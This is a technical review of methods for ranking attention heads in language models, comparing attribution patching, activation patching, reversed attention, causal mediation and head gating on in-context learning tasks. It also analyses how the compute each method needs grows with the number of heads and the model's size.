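The most useful evidence would come from patching every head in larger current models, on natural prompts, and comparing the results with the gradient estimates. Zhang and colleagues did some of this by patching every head in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on IOI, factual completion and subject-verb agreement, but they concentrated on the size of the errors and the ten largest effects. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* reports the largest full comparison, covering all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods' top-50 lists overlapped by 90% and their top-150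 lists by 91%, so the agreement extends well beyond the top 20. But the result covers only one model, and the task was to complete artificial patterns of words.

For factual recall, the prompts should swap one real entity for another, so that the patch carries a different fact rather than the effects of a random token. The comparison should report the overlap between the top heads from gradients and from patching, both for single prompts and for the average over prompts, because the two can differ a lot. It should also report how closely patching rankings from two separate samples of prompts agree. If those rankings share only 85% of their top 20 heads, a gradient ranking that shares 85% with either of them is about as good as anyone could expect.

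## Where rankings part on in-context learning tasks

Attribution patching approximates the effect of patching, so any difference between the two rankings counts as an error in attribution patching. On in-context learning tasks, researchers have compared reversed attention, zero ablation and the function vector procedure, which measure different quantities. These methods could rank heads differently even if every score were exact, so comparing them requires a separate test. Katz and Wolf used their unmasking test, which sets every head's output to zero and then restores the heads in ranked order.

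### The unmasking results

The test covered 21 tasks and four models: GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. Fifteen of the tasks were in-context learning tasks, posed with 0, 1, 5 and 10 worked examples. The other six used prompts in ordinary words, such as "Blogger was created by". Each method ranked the heads for a task using 25 examples, and accuracy was measured on a separate third of the data.

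Reversed attention orders the heads by the norm of their matrices. Its main competitor was causal mediation by zero ablation, which removes one head at a time from the intact model and puts the heads whose removal does the most harm first. The areas under the accuracy curve for GPT-2 XL were as follows (higher is better):

| Task | Mediation, 1 example | Reversed attention, 1 example | Mediation, 5 examples | Reversed attention, 5 examples |
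|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| First word alphabetically | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Middle word of three | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Country's capital | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Next item in a series | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

With one example in the prompt, mediation is ahead on four of the six tasks, but with five examples, reversed attention is ahead on all six. Katz and Wolf conclude that mediation does well when the prompt has too few examples for the model to do the task, and that reversed attention does better once the model can do it.

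The results across all 15 tasks are less one-sided. With ten examples in GPT-2 XL, reversed attention scored higher on eight tasks, mediation scored higher on five, and they tied on two. Mediation was clearly better on putting verbs into the past tense (0.77 against 0.69) and on capitals (0.55 against 0.40). It also scored higher on the past tense in GPT-J (0.82 against 0.69). But in Llama 2 7B, reversed attention scored higher on all 15 tasks.

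The same split between models appears on the natural questions when the prompt contains no worked examples:

| Question | GPT-2 XL, mediation | GPT-2 XL, reversed attention | Llama 2 7B, mediation | Llama 2 7B, reversed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's headquarters | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Country's capital | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Landmark's country | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
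| Athlete's sport | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Past tense | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Product's maker | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The results for OPT-1.3B and GPT-J resemble those for GPT-2 XL, with reversed attention ahead on only one question in each model. Katz and Wolf again attribute this to the model's ability, since reversed attention did better on questions the model could already answer.

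Mediation's scores in Llama 2 7B are also erratic. On the question about capitals, they rose from 0.05 with no worked examples to 0.71 with one, then fell to 0.33 with five and 0.34 with ten. Reversed attention rose from 0.43 with no examples to 0.52 with one, and scored 0.57 with both five and ten. Since adding one example can change mediation's score that much, its lower scores may have causes unrelated to how well it measures a head's effect.

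### Baselines with no information about the task

Katz and Wolf also report baselines that make the Llama results look rather different. One restores the heads from the last layer to the first. Another restores the heads with the smallest forward attention norm first, which requires running the model but not knowing the right answers. With ten examples in Llama 2 7B, the areas were:

| Order of restoring | Athlete's sport | Capitalise a word | Country's capital | Antonym | Next item |
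|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Mediation, function vector version | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mediation, zero ablation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Last layer to first | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Smallest attention norm first | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Reversed attention | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Ranking heads by layer, from last to first, beat ranking them by zero ablation on at least 14 of the 15 ten-example tasks. The layer ranking doesn't depend on the task, the prompt or differences between heads in the same layer.

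Restoring the layers from last to first does well because Llama 2 7B can answer many of these prompts without attention in its early layers, as long as the later layers are working. If accuracy jumped from 0 to 1 at a single point, an area of 0.53 would put the jump at 47% of the heads, or roughly the last half of the model. Restoring the layers from first to last on the same task scored only 0.07.

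The unmasking test therefore favours any ranking that puts late heads first. Zero ablation may put early heads first instead, because removing an early head from the intact model can disturb everything after it, which gives the head a high score. Restoring that same head while the others are still zeroed achieves little by itself. Reversed attention may well favour late heads. The top-ranked heads that Katz and Wolf show as examples include one in the last layer of GPT-2 small and one in layer 22 of OPT-350m, which has 24 layers.

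The attention baseline suggests that reversed attention has another advantage, unrelated to the task. A row of attention weights has a norm of 1 when all the attention goes to one token, and 0.5 when four tokens share it equally. Restoring heads with the smallest norms first therefore leaves those with concentrated attention until last, and many of these are probably idle heads fixed on the first token. Reversed attention also puts such heads last, because its matrix vanishes when the softmax saturates. This apparent weakness may help in this test if most saturated heads do nothing useful.

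On the question about capitals with no worked examples, the attention baseline scored 0.58 in Llama 2 7B and reversed attention scored 0.43. But reversed attention beat both baselines on most tasks, often by a wide margin, so it seems to contain information about which heads matter for a task. The baselines show that its lead over mediation is a poor measure of how much information it contains.

Mediation could measure each head's causal effect perfectly and still rank heads badly by their usefulness in rebuilding a model from zeros, because the two are different properties. The results also come from old models, released between 2019 and 2023, the largest of which has only about 7 billion parameters.

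Even leaving the test aside, the methods differ in several ways at once:

| Method | What changes in the head | Sign of the effect | State of the other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed attention | Nothing; it uses the gradient on attention scores | Discarded | Normal |
| Mediation, zero ablation | Output becomes zero | Kept | Normal |
| Mediation, function vector version | Output becomes the task's mean | Kept | Reading shuffled examples |
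| Causal head gating | A gate scales the output | Separate scores for helping and interfering | Gated as well |

Any of these differences could change how the heads rank, as could the token positions a method covers and the number of examples in the prompt.

### Heads that work against the answer

Zero ablation keeps the sign of each head's effect, so heads that make the right answer less likely rank last. Reversed attention discards the sign, so those heads may rank high and be restored early. This difference probably explains much of mediation's lead when prompts have few examples.

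When GPT-2 XL had to capitalise a word after one worked example, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.64 for mediation's ranking and 0.10 for reversed attention's. The full model's accuracy was only 0.44 in Katz and Wolf's separate experiment on attention patching. An area can't exceed the highest point of its curve, so a partly restored model must have got at least 64% of the answers right at some stage. It apparently did better than the full model because the heads that interfere were still switched off.

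OPT-1.3B shows the same effect more clearly when the prompt has no examples. Mediation has an area of 0.29, while the full model has an accuracy of 0.01. (The attention patching experiment used prompts of a single length, so the comparison is approximate, but this gap is hard to explain that way.) A prompt with no examples gives the model a word but no hint that it should capitalise it. The ranking supplies that hint, because mediation tests each head on 25 prompts with known answers and finds the heads that push towards a capitalised word. Restoring those heads first amounts to a crude form of training.

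With five examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL capitalises 98% of the words correctly, which leaves little to gain from suppressing opposing heads. Mediation's area is then 0.52 and reversed attention's is 0.50. Some of the reversal between one example and five may therefore come from mediation losing the advantage it had from suppressing those heads, rather than from reversed attention getting better at finding the heads the model uses.

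Wang (2026), who is not the lead author of the IOI study, studied opposing heads directly in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*. Each prompt contains four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B, then a fifth, unlabelled pair. The model must infer the rule, for example that the label is A when the digits add up to more than 7. Wang tested six combinations, pairing two families of rules with three Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

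The procedure has three steps:

1. Find candidate heads by projecting each head's output onto the direction that separates the two labels, and checking how far the result depends on the labels in the examples.
2. Keep the query fixed, change the rule that the examples follow, and measure each candidate's direct effect on the answer. Heads that support the right label are writers, and heads that oppose it are cancellers.
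3. Fix these assignments and remove each group on 500 new prompts.

Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it appeared on both kinds of rule. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across all six combinations, while removing the writers lowered it in all six. In Pythia-410M on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. Scoring the two groups together would therefore make these 14 heads look irrelevant.

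The sign of a head's effect also depends on the task. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads that Wang identified as cancellers on one family of rules supported the right answer on antonyms but still opposed it on capitals. A score that averages over tasks, like Todd and colleagues', can be near zero for a head that helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

These models were not good at the task, though. With two possible labels, Pythia-410M got 54.6% right before the cancellers were removed and 61.4% afterwards. Opposing heads might matter less, or behave differently, in a model that has clearly learned the rule. The title is also slightly too strong. A function vector sums the outputs of the heads with the highest positive scores, so it would never include a head that opposed the answer on every task. Wang's two populations are better described as heads that respond to the labels in the examples.

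The choice of metric can also determine whether removing heads appears to help or hurt. When Wang removed both groups from Pythia-410M on the other family of rules, the average log-probability difference fell by 0.14 while accuracy rose by 8.4 points. A few large losses can lower the average even if many small gains turn wrong answers into right ones. The unmasking test measures accuracy, so it could disagree with a mediation score for this reason alone.

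### Replacement values and the heads that carry the task

Katz and Wolf also tested the function vector version of mediation, and its ranking often did no better than random order. On antonyms with five examples in GPT-2 XL, it scored 0.03, compared with 0.09 for random order.

This result doesn't necessarily count against the procedure, which selects heads whose average output can provide information about the task when the examples don't. If all heads start at zero and these are restored first, the model gets that information before it has any of the heads needed to carry out the task.

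*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) demonstrates this dependence well. The task is completing Yang and colleagues' ABA and ABB word patterns. In their three-stage account, abstraction heads convert words into symbols such as A and B, symbolic induction heads predict the next symbol, and retrieval heads turn that symbol back into a word.

Wessel summed the average outputs of 29 heads in Gemma 2-2B and injected the result into prompts that contained only an unfinished pattern. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 1% to 86%. With nine retrieval heads switched off, accuracy after the same injection was only 13%. Switching off seven symbolic induction heads left accuracy at 65% on ABA and did not change it on ABB. The injected vector can therefore largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but it has little effect without the retrieval heads that act on it.

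Yang and colleagues had already reported that the heads with high function vector scores were largely the symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.82. This gives some independent support for what the function vector procedure selects. Wessel chose the 29 heads with a significance test on this task, not with Todd and colleagues' ranking, so Wessel's vector isn't quite a replication.

Ordinary induction heads may also explain in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. It works on the words themselves, whereas a symbolic induction head works on their places in a pattern. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models. According to Wang, they found that function vector heads had a greater effect on accuracy when the prompt included a few worked examples, especially in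 larger models.

If so, ranking heads by how strongly they show the induction pattern would put the wrong heads first for many of these tasks. But the comparison seems to favour function vector heads somewhat, because their score measures an effect on the right answer, while researchers usually identify induction heads by where they attend.

### Token positions

The function vector procedure measures a head's output at the last token, just before the model answers. It can therefore give a score of zero to an essential head that acts earlier in the prompt.

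A ranking based only on the last token would miss the abstraction heads, for example, because they write to the third word of each worked example. Wessel had to patch them there, and patched the other two groups at the last token. On prompts with one worked example, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 17% of the time. Copying in the retrieval heads' outputs from a ten-example prompt raised this to 67%, and copying in the outputs of all three groups raised it to 88%.

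Reversed attention covers every position because the norm includes all the rows of the matrix. It may not weight each position fairly, but it can detect a head that prepares information in the middle of the prompt.

Changing different parts of the prompt has a similar effect. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions paired with words, followed by a description whose word the model had to supply. They corrupted the prompt in three ways, by changing the example descriptions, the example words, or the final description. They then restored part of the model's internal state and measured the log-probability of the right word.

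They didn't intervene on single heads, but the same three prompts would give three head rankings. Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers, which is closest to altering the words in the examples. Shuffling leaves the query unchanged, so a head that reads only the query behaves the same in both runs and gets little credit. Zero ablation could rank such a head highly, because it also removes the information the head carries from the query.

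### The number of examples

Wessel's results are evidence against the model using different heads when it has more examples, at least for abstract rules. Such a change would be the simplest explanation for a ranking method that does well with one example and badly with five.

Wessel repeated Yang and colleagues' patching with one to ten examples in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Gemma, at least four of the top five symbolic induction heads and at least four of the top five retrieval heads stayed the same each time the number of examples changed. Agreement between the rankings, measured with more weight on the top of the list, was between 0.81 and 0.94 for these heads, compared with 0.12 expected by chance. For abstraction heads, which have weaker effects, it was between 0.66 and 0.91.

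The size of the effects did change. The score of the strongest symbolic induction head for the ABB rule rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. The increase was steepest between two and four examples, where accuracy also rose most. Wessel concludes that more examples strengthen a signal through heads the model could already use, rather than bringing new heads into use.

If the effects are eight times smaller with one example but the noise is about the same, the measured order will be less reliable even if the true order hasn't changed. This may have happened in Qwen 3-4B, where Wessel found the most reordering. Only one of its top five symbolic induction heads stayed in the top five throughout, though four of its top ten stayed in the top ten. Wessel attributes the changes to leading heads swapping places, not to new heads entering.

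Twenty-five examples may be too few to estimate small effects for the 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B. Katz and Wolf could test this by using mediation to rank the heads on two separate sets of 25 prompts and comparing the results. If the two rankings differ from each other as much as the mediation ranking differs from the reversed-attention one, the difference between the methods may be sampling noise.

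Wessel's task has an unusually simple structure because the answer is always one of the words in the prompt. Naming a capital also requires stored knowledge, and the heads involved could change more as examples accumulate. Wessel found the same result on letter-string analogies that can't be solved by copying, but those are also abstract patterns.

### Redundancy and other routes to the answer

Zero ablation ranks a head too low when other heads can substitute for it. This does more harm in the unmasking test because the substitutes also start out switched off.

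One of Katz and Wolf's results suggests this matters a lot in Llama 2 7B. On the plain question about capitals, the mediation ranking scored 0.05 both forward and in reverse, while random order scored 0.31. Because performance recovered so late in both directions, some indispensable heads must be near the top of the list and others near the bottom. The heads near the bottom are those whose removal from the intact model did no harm or even raised the score for the right answer. Redundancy or random error in small effects could explain why some indispensable heads rank there.

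Sorting by the absolute size of the effect might have helped, because it would rank heads with large negative scores higher. A redundant head whose removal has no effect would still rank low.

Joint scoring is designed for that situation, and Nam and colleagues compared their learned gates with causal mediation on the same heads. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and six function vector tasks (antonyms, capitalising, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals), with ten examples in every prompt. They classed a head as important under mediation if its score was at least three standard deviations above the mean, then checked whether those heads also had high facilitation scores.

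They did, and the difference from the remaining heads was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-8}$). Nam and colleagues found a similar result for the three groups of heads involved in ABA and ABB patterns, which they identified by repeating Yang and colleagues' patching. In both cases they used each head's highest facilitation score across several fits.

Heads that mediation selects usually matter under gating too, but gating also marks many other heads as facilitating. Nam and colleagues expected this, and describe mediation as precise but likely to miss heads, and gating as more sensitive but less precise.

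Some of the extra heads are probably substitutes. Others may do work that every prompt requires, such as reading the format or producing a word in the right language. Closing the gates on those heads would harm the answer, but patching a shuffled prompt can't reveal them. Comparing average scores can't distinguish the two groups.

A model can also reach the answer by a second route that bypasses the top-ranked heads. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) found such a route in a current model that reads images. They showed it two pictures with the same made-up label and asked which of two other pictures should get that label. One option repeated the objects from the examples, and the other repeated the relation between them, such as small, large, small.

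Minegishi and colleagues patched each head in Gemma-4-26B and found that most had negligible effects. A head in layer 28 supported the relational choice most strongly, and a head in layer 12 supported the choice based on objects. When they set the three strongest relational heads to zero, the model's direct answers fell to chance. But when they let the model reason in words before answering, with the same heads still set to zero, it chose the relational option 100% of the time.

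Those three heads were necessary for direct answers, as the patching result indicated, but it would be wrong to conclude that they were necessary for the task. The distinction matters more for current models than for GPT-2 XL, because people now often use current models with step-by-step reasoning, while most head rankings come from the single token that follows the prompt.

However, the heads also mattered on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, not only on the artificial pictures. Removing the three heads from Gemma-4-26B, or the corresponding three from the 31-billion-parameter version, lowered accuracy on the puzzles more than removing three random heads did.

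### Experiments that would separate the causes

Some of the explanations can be tested with existing scores. Katz and Wolf already have a signed effect for each head from zero ablation, so they could sort the heads by the absolute value of that effect and rerun the unmasking test. If sign explains the results, mediation should lose much of its lead on prompts with one example. If the indispensable heads near the bottom of the Llama rankings have large effects of the wrong sign, zero ablation's results on Llama should improve too.

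Another check would restore as many heads from each layer at every stage as reversed attention does, but choose them at random within the layer. If the area hardly changed, the method's success would come from favouring certain layers. If the area dropped to about the level of last-to-first order, the ranking would contain information about individual heads.

A fuller experiment would score every head by attribution patching, reversed attention and mediation on the same prompts, with 1, 5 and 10 examples. Katz and Wolf didn't include attribution patching, which also uses gradients, so we can't tell from their results whether reversed attention differs from mediation because it uses gradients or because it measures something else. Attribution patching with zero as the replacement value estimates the effect of zero ablation. If it reproduced the zero-ablation ranking but not the reversed attention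 ranking, approximation error would be unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Researchers could then change one choice at a time. They could replace zero ablation with mean ablation while keeping the prompts and token positions fixed, then measure at all token positions instead of only the last, then compare signed with unsigned rankings. To test for redundancy, they could remove the top-ranked heads, score the remaining heads again, and see which scores grow.

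The unmasking test would need to start from average outputs as well as zeros. Each curve should also be shown with the full model's accuracy, so readers can see when a partly restored model outperforms the full one.

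## How compute grows with the number of heads

Those experiments would require comparing several methods on the same heads and prompts, which could take a lot of compute. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads. Zero-ablating each head on 25 prompts for every combination of 15 tasks and three numbers of examples takes 1.15 million forward passes. Attribution patching would need the equivalent of about 4,500.

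Gradients save a lot of compute, but they aren't always necessary. When prompts are short, researchers usually have enough compute to patch every head, even in a model with 8 billion parameters. They need gradients when they split heads into smaller pieces, and gradients become more useful as prompts get longer, prompt sets get bigger or models grow.

### Passes per prompt pair

In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass because it computes two products for each weight matrix, one for the gradient of the inputs and one for the gradient of the weights. Ranking heads requires only the first, so freezing the weights can bring the arithmetic in a backward pass close to that of a forward pass. The table below still counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which slightly favours patching in the comparison.

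$N$ is the number of heads and $L$ is the number of layers. The last column converts all compute to forward passes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. It omits the runs that store clean and corrupted activations where they would barely change the total.

| Method | Passes per prompt pair | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $N$ forward | 1,024 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
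| Reversed attention (one prompt, no pair) | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 |
| AtP* | 2 forward, 1 backward, then under 2 forward and up to $L$ backward | up to 70 |
| Integrated gradients, each head separately, 10 points | $10N$ forward, $10N$ backward | 30,720 |
| Integrated gradients, all heads together, 10 points | 10 forward, 10 backward | 30 |
| Second-order correction, all heads together, one step | 2 forward, 2 backward | 6 |
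| Second-order correction, each head separately, one step | 2 forward, $N+1$ backward | about 2,050 |
| Causal head gating, $T$ updates per fit | $3T$ forward, $3T$ backward | $9T$ |
| Random-subset patching, $m$ runs | $m$ forward | $m$ |

Most of the compute in AtP* goes to GradDrop's extra backward passes. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results cuts these from $L$ to $(L+1)/2$, which would lower the total from 70 to 39.

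Counting passes underestimates the compute needed for the second-order correction, because its second backward pass also has to go back through the first. Zhang and Wang found that the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching on three models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, compared with the 1.5 times expected from the pass counts.

The compute per gating update doesn't depend on the number of heads, but gating needs many updates. Suppose each of the three fits makes 500 updates on batches of 8 prompts. One random seed then takes as much compute as 36,000 forward passes, which is about the same as patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B on 35 prompt pairs. Ten seeds would take about as much as patching on 350 pairs.

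With 25 examples per task, the number Katz and Wolf used, reversed attention takes the equivalent of 75 forward passes to rank the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL, and causal mediation takes the equivalent of 30,000.

### Splitting heads into smaller pieces

Researchers need many more patches when they score each head's query, key, value and output separately at every token, as Kramár and colleagues do.

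Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 queries and 32 outputs, but only 8 keys and 8 values, because four heads share each key and value. That makes 80 sites to patch per layer and 2,560 in the model. Patching each site separately at every position of a 1,024-token prompt takes 2,621,440 patches, compared with about 4.2 million if heads shared nothing. Patching a shared key changes all four heads that use it, so its score applies to the four heads as a group.

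A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 16 trillion for this model and prompt. If a GPU sustains 200 trillion operations per second, a pass takes about 0.08 seconds. Patching the 1,024 whole heads then takes 84 seconds, but patching all 2.6 million pieces takes 60 hours. Patching all the pieces for 100 prompt pairs takes about 250 days.

Attribution patching takes about a third of a second per pair in either case, because the only extra work is a short multiplication for each piece.

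Even so, heads are easier to rank than neurons because there are far fewer of them. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of the same length, treating each token position separately. They also say that their method offers no benefit for large components and short prompts, where patching poses no performance problem. They were thinking mainly of whole layers, but the same reasoning applies to whole heads in small and medium-sized models.

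### Growth with model size

In a standard transformer, most parameters are in weight matrices whose size grows with the square of the width $d$. The total $P$ is therefore roughly proportional to $Ld^2$. If depth and width grow in proportion and every head keeps the same width $d_{head}$, then

$$P \propto Ld^2 \propto d^3, \qquad N = L\cdot\frac{d}{d_{head}} \propto d^2 \propto P^{2/3}$$

For a prompt of fixed length, a forward pass takes compute proportional to the number of parameters, $P$. Patching each of the $N$ heads therefore takes compute proportional to $N \times P$, which grows as $P^{5/3}$, while the compute for attribution patching and reversed attention grows as $P$. A model with ten times as many parameters has 4.6 times as many heads, so patching them all takes 46 times as much compute, while a gradient method takes ten times as much.

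GradDrop falls between the two. It needs one backward pass per layer, and the number of layers grows as $P^{1/3}$, so its compute grows as $P^{4/3}$.

The Llama 3 models follow this rule fairly well. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters multiplies the size by about 51, which predicts 14 times as many heads. The number actually rises from 1,024 to 16,128, nearly 16 times as many. A full sweep of the larger model takes about 800 times as much compute as one of the smaller model.

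The rule works less well across families, because designers choose different proportions. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has more heads than Llama-3.1-8B because its heads are half as wide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but fewer than half as many heads as Llama-3.1-405B. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, sometimes a small share, and the compute for a pass depends on the parameters used.

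For whole heads, doubling the prompt length doubles the compute needed for both a sweep and a gradient method, at least until attention accounts for most of the arithmetic. But if researchers patch each position separately, doubling the length also doubles the number of patches, so the sweep takes four times as much compute.

### What pass counts leave out

Changing a head in layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged, so a program can store the residual stream at each layer and start each patched run at the layer being patched. Averaged over all layers, this nearly halves the computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, patching every head takes the equivalent of 528 full passes instead of 1,024.

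Patching only the last token, as the function vector procedure does, saves even more compute. Later positions can't influence earlier ones, so the patch changes nothing at the other positions. The program can store their keys and values and recompute only the last token. On a 100-token prompt, 1,024 of these patches take about as much arithmetic as ten ordinary forward passes, or five if the program also reuses the outputs of earlier layers. That is nearly as little arithmetic as attribution patching requires, and the results are exact.

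Batching also saves time, because a single short prompt leaves most of a GPU idle and the GPU can run many patched copies at once. Zhang and colleagues report times for exact patches of neurons in Gemma-2-9B: 2,416 patches took 16.4 seconds on one task and 5,664 took 21.8 seconds on another, or about 4 to 7 milliseconds per patch. At that speed, the 1.15 million ablations in Llama 2 7B would take about 1.2 to 2.2 hours. The actual time would depend on the hardware and the length of the prompts, but the experiment would still be practical if it took much longer.

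Patching needs less memory than methods that use a backward pass. A forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them, but an ordinary backward pass needs them again. Each MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B computes an intermediate vector of 14,336 numbers per token. Storing just these vectors for all 32 layers, at two bytes per number, takes 0.92 megabytes per token, or 92 gigabytes for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Storing the results of only a few layers and recomputing the rest during the backward pass saves most of this memory but adds about one forward pass. The second-order correction needs even more memory because it also has to store a record of the first backward pass.

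Reversed attention has its own memory problem on long prompts, because each head's matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens. At two bytes per entry, the matrices for all 1,024 heads take 2.1 gigabytes with 1,024 tokens and 137 gigabytes with 8,192. The ranking uses only the norm of each matrix, so a program can compute the norms one layer at a time and discard the matrices, which reduces the 137 gigabytes to about 4. But many fast implementations of attention never write out the full matrix, so a researcher who needs it may have to use a slower one.

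Software for serving models usually runs only forward passes, so a researcher who can edit activations there can patch heads but can't run attribution patching, which needs gradients. Companies that offer a model only through a text API typically allow neither method.

Gradients can also miss part of the computation. For example, an ordinary gradient treats DeepSeek-V4-Pro's selection of compressed entries as fixed, so it misses any effect a head has by changing which entries a later layer selects. Patching the head captures that effect.

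Another quick score, a component's direct effect on the output, needs no backward pass. Kramár and colleagues point out that it is easy to compute for all components at once. It requires stored activations and one multiplication per head. But it gives zero to any head output that acts only through other heads, which includes every output at positions before the last token.

### Where the 25 GPU-days come from

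Zhang and Wang argue that only their second-order correction remains practical at 8 billion parameters. Integrated gradients with 10 points for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and they estimate it would take about 25 GPU-days for one task. Their correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

The count of 10,240 backward passes is right, but the comparison leaves out exact patching. Each backward pass also needs a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to 30,720 forward passes per prompt. Exact patching takes 1,024. If integrated gradients would take 25 days, patching every head on the same hardware should take a thirtieth of that, or about 20 hours. This is within the range Zhang and Wang report for their correction.

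They must also have patched all 1,024 heads already, because they measure their errors for Llama-3.1-8B against the patching effects, and finding the five heads with the largest effects requires patching every head. With their 50 to 200 prompts per task, that takes 51,200 to 204,800 forward passes. Patching gives the exact answer with less compute than integrated gradients, so it makes little sense to call integrated gradients infeasible at this scale as though the exact answer were out of reach.

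The reported GPU-hours are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method. One part of the paper gives two backward passes per head for each prompt, while an appendix gives two per prompt for all heads together. Integrated gradients should take 5 times as long as the correction by the first count and 5,120 times as long by the second, but the reported times imply a ratio between 21 and 250.

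The paper's timings for smaller models suggest that the shared calculation should take much less than 28.7 hours. It took 8.9 seconds per prompt on Pythia-2.8B. Scaling by model size gives about 25 seconds per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 1.4 hours for 200 prompts. The reported hours may include the exact patches, which would explain much of the difference. The paper's total of about 25 GPU-hours for all its experiments apparently excludes the larger models, since one task on those models took up to 28.7 hours alone.

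### When a correction is worth computing

Any correction that needs a separate backward pass for each head takes more compute than the exact patch it estimates, so it is not a practical way to rank heads.

The same argument applies to correcting only the suspicious heads. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang obtained 97% of the benefit of full correction with 28% of the compute by correcting only heads with high values of their reliability score. Patching the chosen heads instead would be better, because it takes less compute and leaves no error in their scores.

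Corrections can still be worthwhile when many components or connections share the same passes. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang scored 32,491 connections between components on 100 examples. Patching every connection on every example would take over 3 million forward passes. Plain gradient estimates took 1.6 seconds, joint integrated gradients took 4.9 and the one-step correction took 5.8. That is less than two microseconds per connection on each example, so the connections must share passes.

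In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 179,749 connections, the correction added only 0.2 seconds to the 5.9 seconds that plain estimates took. These timings look rough, though, because the five-step version ran faster than the one-step version in GPT-2 small. The corrected scores also include interactions between components.

Guided-AP is another exception, because it uses each exact patch to correct many other estimates. Zhang and colleagues compared it with simply patching the neurons that had the largest gradient estimates in Gemma-2-9B. To reduce the average error to 1% of the total effect on indirect object identification, the simple approach needed 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. But on subject-verb agreement, the simple approach needed only 32 patches and was about three times as fast as Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the 1% target.

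The advantage of leaving most components unpatched should be smaller for attention heads than for neurons, since a layer with 14,336 neurons may have only 16 or 32 heads.

Learning corrections from one set of prompts and reusing them on others saves compute only if the analysis covers many prompts. Where learning which heads to patch helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would save as much compute as it used after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts. Correcting the average effects would reach that point after 500 to 2,700 prompts. Katz and Wolf used 25 examples per task, and Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts. For studies of that size, it is usually better to use the compute for more patches.

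### Patching several heads at once

Researchers can also reduce the number of patches without using gradients. In random-subset patching, each run patches a random subset of heads, including each head with probability $p$. A head's score is the average effect of the runs that patched it minus the average effect of the runs that didn't.

If the heads' effects simply add up, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the effects. Write $I_j$ for the effect of head $j$. On one prompt pair, the other heads add random variation with a variance of about $p(1-p)\sum_j I_j^2$. Of the $m$ runs, about $mp$ include the head under study and $m(1-p)$ leave it out. The variance of the difference between the two averages is then

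$$p(1-p)\sum_j I_j^2\left(\frac{1}{mp}+\frac{1}{m(1-p)}\right) = \frac{\sum_j I_j^2}{m}$$

The probability $p$ cancels out, and the number of heads appears only through the sum. Suppose 20 heads each have an effect of 0.2 and the rest have almost none. The sum is 0.8, so 320 runs give a standard error of 0.05. That is enough to find the 20 heads, with about a third of the runs needed to patch all 1,024. Lowering the standard error to 0.02 takes 2,000 runs, about twice as many as patching every head.

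The method is therefore more attractive for the 2.6 million smaller pieces. If a few of them account for most of the effect, a couple of thousand runs might still be enough.

Kramár and colleagues show that if heads interact in pairs, the bias in a head's score is $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the others, so a small $p$ keeps the bias low. With many prompt pairs, each run can use a different one, so the number of runs needn't grow in proportion to the number of prompt pairs.

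Fixed blocks are easier to interpret. The researcher divides $N$ components into blocks of size $B$, patches each block as a unit, then patches the members of the blocks with the largest effects one at a time. If $c$ blocks contain everything important, the total is

$$\frac{N}{B} + cB$$

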